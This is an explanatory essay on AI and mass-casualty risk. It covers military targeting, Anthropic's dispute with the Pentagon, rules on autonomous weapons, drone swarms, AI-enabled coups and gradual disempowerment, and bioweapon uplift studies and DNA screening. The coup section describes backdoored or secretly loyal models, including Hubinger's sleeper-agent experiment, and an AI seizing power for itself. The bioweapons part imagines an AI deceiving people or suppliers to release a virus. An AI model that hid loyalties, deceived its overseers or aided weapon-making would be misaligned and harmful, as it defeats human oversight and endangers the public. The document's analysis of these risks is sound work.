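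Evidence that AI makes each strike safer is harder to find. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. According to the headline, civilian harm increased when AI arrived. That doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, a month before the Pentagon set up Project Maven. Military Times reports that Maven is only about 60 per cent accurate at identifying objects.

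Minab is a warning about AI in targeting, but it is also the best argument for more of it. Some targeting experts want software to compare military targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check might well have found the school, which had its own website. It would use AI to remove targets from a list, while most of the systems described here help armies add them. An army could also use the hours AI saves to review each target more closely, but in a war there is pressure to move on to the next target instead.

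### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a $200 million contract was also partly about whether a person must approve each strike. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Anthropic wanted to keep its safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

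Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports a more practical argument from the government's lawyers, who said the restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation.

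When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage, and no American company had publicly received it before. Anthropic sued in two courts over two separate designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first in March 2026 and ruled in August that it was "illegal and baseless" and a punishment for criticising the government. But in Washington, an appeals court upheld the second on 25 September by two votes to one.

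The appeals judges said that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions the company builds into Claude would block tasks the contract allowed. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though other parts of the government may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

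Anthropic had not objected to AI in targeting as such. Its restriction concerned weapons that need no human approval, and Claude was ranking targets in Iran while the company and the Pentagon were in dispute. The strike on Minab could have happened in the same way even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon has a strong argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. That is a weaker reason for punishing a supplier that won't sell on those terms, since, as Lin wrote, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Allowing "any lawful purpose" also restricts little while there is so little law on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 went further in the Pentagon's direction. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, it prevents AI companies from withdrawing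 a deployed model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns.

### American rules and the UN talks

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Commanders could arguably exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, without seeing what it hits.

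Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of current systems. But NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's report, quotes the April doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval, because the attack goes ahead if the person monitoring is distracted, instead of waiting for a decision.

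The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an updated directive within 90 days, or by early September. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. The Senate panel's proposal would write firmer requirements into law, including human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets.

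Written rules also need staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. That is partly reassuring, since careful developers should find risks. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

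No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the member states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted finished by the end of 2026.

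About 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention works by consensus among 128 members, so one government can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of using this rule to block progress. Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the UN framework. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did that successfully, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if the countries that build the most advanced ones stayed out.

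### Cheap weapons in large numbers

A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot for as long as it flies. If drones could find and attack targets by themselves, a small crew could launch thousands, and the size of an attack would depend on how many drones the attacker could buy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that this would make drones weapons of mass destruction. As a hypothetical example, 10,000 drones at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, and if one in ten killed someone, 1,000 people would die. A million drones would kill 100,000 at the same rate. That would be a mass-casualty event, though far from extinction. A government could carry out such an attack on its own people as well as on an enemy.

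Drones are already built on this scale. Ukraine said it built more than two million in 2024. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, with a mission that includes "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command's purpose is to defeat expensive weapons with cheap ones. But mass production would also lower prices and spread the technology, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

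AI weapons still have serious difficulty recognising targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This difficulty protects soldiers much better than civilians, because people in a street don't wear camouflage and an attacker willing to kill anyone doesn't need to know who they are.

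Small drones have short ranges and carry little explosive, whoever uses them, and walls or even nets can stop many of them. Jamming the radio link defeats many piloted drones but does little against one that needs no link, so autonomy removes one of the defences that armies now rely on. Supplies are a bigger obstacle for a group without a state behind it, which would have to buy or build thousands of drones, fit them with explosives, and store and launch them without the police noticing.

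## Rulers or small groups using AI against a population

A government with a large stock of cheap autonomous weapons could turn them on its own citizens. This is the serious form of the culling claim, and unlike the stories about a secret depopulation plan, it doesn't require anyone to be planning it today. It assumes that someone in power wants a great many people dead or doesn't care whether they live, that AI does the work of the people whose cooperation that person would otherwise need, and that no rival, at home or abroad, can intervene.

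Murderous rulers and absent rivals are old problems. What AI might change is the need for cooperation.

### How many people a genocide took

In Rwanda in 1994, government forces, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Estimates of the number of killers ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been every adult in the Hutu majority. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide* (Straus, 2004) tried to replace these guesses with a calculation. Straus interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, and asked how large their groups were and how many places the members came from. On average, each cellule, the smallest administrative unit, supplied 22 attackers to a group. Genocide took place in about 5,852 cellules, which gives an estimate of 128,744 attackers.

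The groups changed from day to day, so Straus raised the average to between 30 and 35. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and subtracted some perpetrators for areas with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 per cent of active adult Hutu men. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) reports a similar number from court records, with between 229,000 and 234,000 people found guilty of violent offences by community courts. Some other researchers arrive at about twice as many.

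Killing on this scale took many people because they did most of the work by hand. Attackers used machetes and clubs more often than guns. Others stood at roadblocks and checked identity cards, which recorded ethnicity, or searched houses, fields and marshes. Only one of Straus's interviewees had attacked alone. Any participant could also warn a neighbour or refuse, and the killers murdered some Hutu for refusing.

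But Straus's figures also suggest that a mass killing may not need a large number of killers. His interviewees admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they killed 126,000 people, about a quarter of the total. Perhaps 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would then have killed the other 374,000, or nearly 19 each. The interviewees were prisoners with reasons to understate what they did, so the real difference between the two groups may be smaller. Human Rights Watch likewise describes soldiers who may each have killed dozens or hundreds of people by firing into crowds, while elsewhere a whole group with clubs killed one person.

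The economist Rogall, however, argues that so many people could be killed only because so many civilians took part. He and Straus could both be right, since people who attacked no one still found the victims and cut off their escape. To repeat such a crime with machines, a ruler would have to replace a fairly small force of killers and a much larger number of searchers, guards and informers.

### What happened in Xinjiang and Myanmar

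The authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there already use software, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that combines camera footage, phone data, checkpoint records and personal files to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that the reasons for flagging someone could include using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to a leaked bulletin published that year by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education" camps and put 706 in criminal detention.

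Xinjiang is good evidence that software can help a state identify and watch a whole ethnic group, but poor evidence that it replaces the people who enforce the orders. The region advertised roughly 90,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, and the authorities sent more than a million officials to stay with local families. The campaign used more people than before and directed them with software. No one has shown how many fewer people the police would have detained using paper files and informers. In 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, found evidence of torture and forced birth prevention but none of mass killing.

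Facebook's software played a different part in Myanmar, by influencing what people believed about the victims. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook ranks posts partly by how likely users are to react to them, and posts that dehumanised the Rohingya drew many reactions. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate, and the company accepted that it had done too little to stop them. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the ranking itself had amplified the hatred.

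Nobody has established how many people joined the violence, or died, because of that ranking. The army had driven out Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. The effect of propaganda has been measured better in Rwanda, where the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad reception of a radio station that called for killing Tutsi. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. The case against Facebook rests on what people posted and saw, without such a comparison. If the ranking helped the army, it did so by winning people over. A ruler with that kind of help still depends on human supporters but finds them more easily.

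### Seizing power with few accomplices

Someone who wants to overthrow a government also needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working. The research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems become good enough to replace soldiers, officials and analysts.
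2. Governments and armies adopt them because they are cheaper and faster, or because rivals have them.
3. A few people, or one person, gain control of what these systems do.
4. They use the systems to take power, and the employees who might once have refused are no longer there.

Forethought describes several ways the third step could happen. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade people, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop the group.

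Researchers have tested part of the secret loyalty scenario. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, which shows that a developer could hide a simple trigger in a model. It is much harder to build a loyalty that lasts through months of complicated events and orders nobody anticipated, and no experiment has shown one.

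AI can't yet replace the people an army needs. Drones that miss most camouflaged targets can't occupy a capital, and Maven still needs commanders and crews. Armies could more plausibly lose some human checks before AI reaches that point. The American memorandum removes one such check by stopping AI companies from withdrawing deployed models from military use on their own. Forethought, by contrast, wants to strengthen checks. It recommends that developers audit systems for hidden loyalties and build systems that won't help with a coup, and that governments buy from several independent suppliers.

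A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would also face a risk. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could hardly use people to monitor it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter.

A coup can also succeed without mass killing, and many coups kill few people. People usually seize a country because they want to rule it, so they would need a further reason to kill its population.

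### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because these systems can't run without people. About 60 per cent of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and that money lets workers buy what they need. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes gains from schooling them, and a government that relies on soldiers and police can't antagonise them or their families too much.

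If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Wages may rise for a while, as people do the remaining tasks, and then collapse before the last task is automated. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits to support everyone, people who had lost their economic power would depend completely on a government that gets nothing from them in return. A government with automated police might also detect a protest before it started.

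Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford food, which they think could plausibly end in extinction. Chin classifies this route as unintentional and involving many agents, so nobody can stop it by catching a culprit, and much of the protection consists of ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

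*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by analogy with the "resource curse". A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens because its money doesn't come from them. Drago and Laine argue that AI that can do any job would put every powerful organisation in that position.

A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its analogy with oil states, arguing that Norway and the Congo, the usual examples of success and failure, differ in too many ways to prove anything about resources. Norway was a stable democracy well before it found oil. Oil states also vary widely in how they treat people they don't tax, which matters more for the culling claim. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait give their citizens little say but generous subsidies, while in Equatorial Guinea a ruling family grew rich on oil and most people stayed poor. Oil wealth is therefore better evidence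 that people could lose political power than that they would be killed. Democracies also support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, and no country has yet had a population in which almost nobody was economically useful.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides into catastrophe almost without opposition. He argues that their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas in history people have organised, gone on strike, passed laws and rejected inventions. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends a trend, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. Much depends on when people resist, because a general strike is powerful only while most people have jobs that matter.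 Jedlička also expects major social conflict, which would make the process less gradual but not necessarily less deadly.

The Oxford economist Carvalho, who also fears extreme inequality, recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions. These measures would have to be adopted while voters still have some leverage.

### From not needing people to killing them

The website *Populectomy.ai* argues that a few people could kill everyone else once AI can replace human helpers, a claim that the other authors mostly avoid. It says large societies exist because anyone who wants to kill many people needs many willing helpers, who don't want to be killed themselves, so cooperation is a better choice than killing. The essay stresses that these incentives are those of humans, not of an AI. It urges people to resist AI development, but also claims that a better future would have a very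 low population, which people might reach without violence.

The Rwandan genocide is a problem for this theory, because the need for helpers didn't prevent it. The organisers recruited some 200,000 helpers by dividing people along ethnic lines, so most of the helpers had no reason to think they would be killed next. But the need for helpers may limit how many people a ruler can kill. Someone who relies on human killers has to spare the killers, their families and the farmers who feed them. The Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia, one of the worst of the last century, caused the deaths of perhaps a quarter of the population. The most worrying part of the argument is that a ruler with machines might have no such limit.

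A ruler would still need a motive, since having no use for people isn't a reason to kill them. The forum post *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* suggests that indifference would be enough (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It argues that states compete for power, that power takes labour and resources, and that people stop being worth their upkeep when AI supplies the labour. But the upkeep might be small. If food costs $3 per person per day, feeding 8.3 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, roughly 8 per cent of today's world output. If automation made the economy ten times larger, the share would be less than 1 per cent, and a ruler would need only a little kindness or vanity to pay it. However, the real price of feeding people could rise if machines competed with farms for land, because farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land and a richer economy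 can't make more of it.

Fear is an older motive for mass killing than saving resources. Rulers have killed people they depended on because they thought them dangerous, as the Khmer Rouge did while relying on forced labour in the rice fields. Surveillance and automated police would make mass killing easy, but they would also make revolt nearly impossible, so a ruler would have little reason to fear one. A ruler could still kill out of hatred or paranoia.

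Supply chains are a stronger obstacle, at least for now. Drones and data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines with more than 100,000 parts each and on factories in Taiwan with tens of thousands of skilled staff. A small group that killed most of humanity this decade would soon have broken machines and nobody to repair them. To avoid this, the group would have to automate mining, power, manufacturing and repair as well as replacing soldiers. Killing a minority doesn't require this automation, because the majority can keep working.

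The group would also depend on engineers until the machines could maintain and improve themselves. Engineers can leak plans, sabotage equipment or seize control. But they are fewer than the soldiers in an army, and a ruler can pay them well or threaten their families. They are therefore a weaker check than a whole population that refuses to cooperate.

Other states may also stop the killing, as Vietnam did when it invaded Cambodia and drove the Khmer Rouge from power. But outsiders can't be relied on. In the middle of the Rwandan genocide, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there to 270, and it was rebels who ended the genocide by winning the war. A nuclear-armed government would be even safer from intervention. But to kill people in other countries, the group would have to defeat or deceive governments that have their own AI systems and weapons. Critch and Tsimerman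 describe how trade might become less of a restraint on war between states. In their story of a drone war, robots make each country so self-sufficient that it no longer needs its trading partners, and governments start to treat one another as expendable.

Most of what a government would need to persecute a minority with AI already exists, apart from the intention. A small group would need much more to kill most of humanity: an automated economy, a motive to kill that persists after it has won, and the failure of all its rivals.

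### A capability is no evidence of a plan

Governments buy cameras and drones for many reasons, and companies build robots to make money, so the arrival of these tools isn't strong evidence of a depopulation plot by itself, though people who believe in one may say they predicted it. A purchase is evidence of a murderous plan only if it is more likely when the plan exists than when it doesn't. In an invented example, a government planning a massacre is certain to buy the equipment, and one without such a plan has a 90% chance of buying it. Someone who had put the odds of a plan at 1 to 1,000 should then raise them only to about 1 to 900 after learning of the purchase.

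Real plans for mass killing leave other kinds of evidence. Straus recounts that scholars who showed that the Rwandan genocide was organised pointed to assassination lists, extremist propaganda, incitement on the radio and the training of militias. Nobody who alleges a global plan today has produced comparable evidence, such as orders, target lists or a budget for killing people who pose no military threat.

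A population can be at risk even if its government has no plan to harm it, because a later government can inherit the equipment and data. A database of a minority's movements would be just as useful to a worse successor.

### Falling births are a different claim

Subhash Kak predicts that job losses to AI will cut births and leave only 100 million people in 2300. His scenario involves no killing. People would die at the usual age, and fewer would be born to replace them.

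He is assuming a large fall in birth rates. To drop from 8.3 billion to 100 million in about 275 years, the population would have to shrink by 1.6 per cent a year. If a generation is 30 years, each would be about 62 per cent the size of the one before. Women worldwide would need to have about 1.3 children on average, starting now, compared with the current average of a little over two. If the population first grows to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as the UN projected in 2024, the average afterwards would have to be about 1.1.

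Such rates are possible, and South Korea's is already lower. But Kak's argument requires every region to reach them and stay there for centuries, without governments or parents changing course. It also requires AI to be the cause, yet birth rates in most rich countries fell below replacement level decades before chatbots could replace workers. Unemployment might lower birth rates further, while free time and cheap help with childcare might raise them. Nobody has data from a fully automated economy to show which effect would be larger.

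Governments can also reduce births on purpose. In Xinjiang, the official birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019, while the authorities were imposing sterilisation and contraceptive devices on Uyghur women. The Uyghur Tribunal based its finding of genocide on those measures. Officials caused the decline in Xinjiang deliberately, using ordinary medical procedures, whereas Kak forecasts a decline that results from billions of private decisions.

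## Biological weapons made with AI help

A few people who released the right contagious disease could in principle kill more people than an army could. The disease would spread on its own, whereas an attacker using drones would have to buy, arm and launch huge numbers of them to kill millions. This is why warnings about the misuse of AI, including Gates's, often discuss bioterrorism.

Terrorists have wanted biological weapons since long before AI, but have found them hard to make. The fear is that AI will give people who want these weapons the skill they have so far lacked.

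### The stages of an attack

An attack would pass through roughly seven stages, and AI would be more useful at some than at others.

| Stage | How AI might help an attacker | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very little, though a chatbot might encourage someone who already has the idea | Few people want to start an epidemic |
| Knowledge | Explains published science and answers follow-up questions | Refusals, and wrong answers that a beginner can't recognise |
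| Materials | Helps to find equipment and suppliers | Checks on orders and customers, and the police |
| Laboratory work | Suggests why an experiment failed | Practical skill, time, equipment and accidents |
| Release | Helps with planning | The attacker may fall ill or get caught, and the agent may not survive |
| Spread | Might one day help to design a more contagious disease | Biology, existing immunity, and people who avoid infection |
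| Response | Helps defenders too, for example with vaccine design | Surveillance, isolation and treatment |

A poison, or a disease that people don't pass on, has no spreading stage, so it harms only those whom the attacker reaches directly.

Two past cases show how much skill has mattered. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and killed nobody with them. It then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a specialist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Researchers now want to know how far AI could help a group like Aum Shinrikyo match the skill of such a specialist.

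### Tests on a computer

The best-known measure of AI's knowledge in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It has 322 hard questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest language models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

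The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows relevant knowledge, not an ability to make a weapon. Scores also differ in how much of the test they cover. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in their version, and warned against reading the result as a score on the whole test. Leaving out the image questions matters because much troubleshooting begins with looking at something.

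A language model that can answer a question correctly may still fail to help a beginner do so. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). That is a large uplift, though a ratio can look impressive when the starting score is low. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was better than the experts but only about half the score of the latest models alone. Those models may be newer than the ones the novices used, which would explain part of the difference.

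Earlier studies were mostly smaller and found smaller effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a randomised exercise from 2024 in which 15 teams played attackers. Language models gave them no significant advantage over the web. By 2025, a controlled trial had measured an uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for the more capable Opus 4. The studies' methods differ too much to establish a trend, but the later results give no reason to assume that an old null result still holds.

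### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners work in a physical laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. A random 77 of them could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

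Both groups spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the methods. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

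Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made a beginner a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

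The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. They calculated that, with so few finishers, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence against a moderate benefit from AI.

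The researchers also made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and keeping the tasks separate. But participants could work only in four-hour sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could continue for years.

A later analysis found that some of the beginners' failures that looked like a lack of practical skill had started with bad advice at the computer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. One task included a decision that needed only computer analysis. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made this decision correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have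 worked, which raises the completion rate to 41 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might well find more uplift, but it might also find less than they expect. The 29 may simply have been the more careful participants, and better advice would not necessarily have brought the others up to their level.

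Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), which thinks future trials could be faster. AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so when a trial that starts today is published, people will probably have stopped using the models it tested.

### Practical skill and supply controls

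Eric Xing compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The comparison fits this trial well, because the participants had all the pieces and most still couldn't put them together. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly told Hindustan Times that an attacker can't just put genetic material into cells and expect a virus to come out.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a paper by SecureBio scientists, argues that people who make this objection treat very different abilities as one barrier. It ranks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, by how long it takes to acquire. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. The paper accepts that expert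 judgement is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills.

The trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells is a classic example of a skill that people supposedly learn from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, which supports Xing, at least for beginners working alone for two months. Jia and colleagues are more persuasive about people with some training, whom the trial excluded.

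Xing's point that supply controls keep chemical weapons rare applies only partly to biology. Hindustan Times reports that kits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses cost a few hundred dollars online. Most of this equipment has ordinary uses, and an attacker who has a living agent can grow more. Controls therefore have to focus on the few materials specific to a dangerous organism.

Others expect AI to overcome the problem of practical skill. Scripps News reports that Thomas Larsen suggested a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares thinks it might not need the person if it could use an automated laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* provides some evidence for part of this, reporting that AI agents outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. An automated laboratory still has an owner, needs supplies and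 breaks down. Automation would remove the need for trained workers, but the checks on who may buy what would remain unless the AI also deceived the suppliers.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which gives the companies a chance to stop an attacker. According to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the company compares an order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

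Gammack, whose own company is among those that screen, calls the practice "largely an honor system", because companies have joined voluntarily and one that skips the checks may win the order. He would benefit commercially if his competitors had to bear the same costs, but his argument holds regardless, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, introduced that January, that would make screening of orders and customers compulsory in the United States.

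AI may also make the database less useful, since someone might use AI to design a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Under an American standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026, companies would be asked to look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported 11 days before that date that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard. In November, according to Homeland Security Newswire, *Science* reported new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

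How soon this weakness matters depends on how original AI's designs are. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI composed whole genomes, 16 of which became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, thinks people have made too much of this. The post compares the model to one that has read many copies of a famous poem and produces a slightly altered version when asked for something similar. If that is right, the designs stayed close to known viruses, and screening by resemblance would still have a good chance of recognising sequences like them, though it would be unwise to rely on that lasting.

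### The companies' danger thresholds

AI companies have defined levels of biological and chemical capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it could meaningfully help people with only basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process on its own.

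Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold (CB stands for "chemical and biological") covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 covers AI that could help more capable groups, such as a team with expert support, produce new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

A company can act before it knows whether a model has crossed such a line. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than saying the models do provide such help, a difference that news reports can easily obscure. But it's a reasonable basis for precautions when a proper trial takes a year.

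By September 2026, the uncertainty extended to more capable groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests had clearly put the company's 2025 models well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For current models, "the evidence is no longer certain", so Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with wider restrictions on biology questions. The company is unsure whether its models pose the kind of danger that CB-2 describes, but it does not say that one has crossed the threshold. The restrictions also hinder people who are developing vaccines, because they ask the same questions.

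### What Anthropic found among its users

As far as Anthropic knows, the same report contains the first public account by an AI company of customers whose work could support biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. Anthropic described five cases in more detail.

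In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals.

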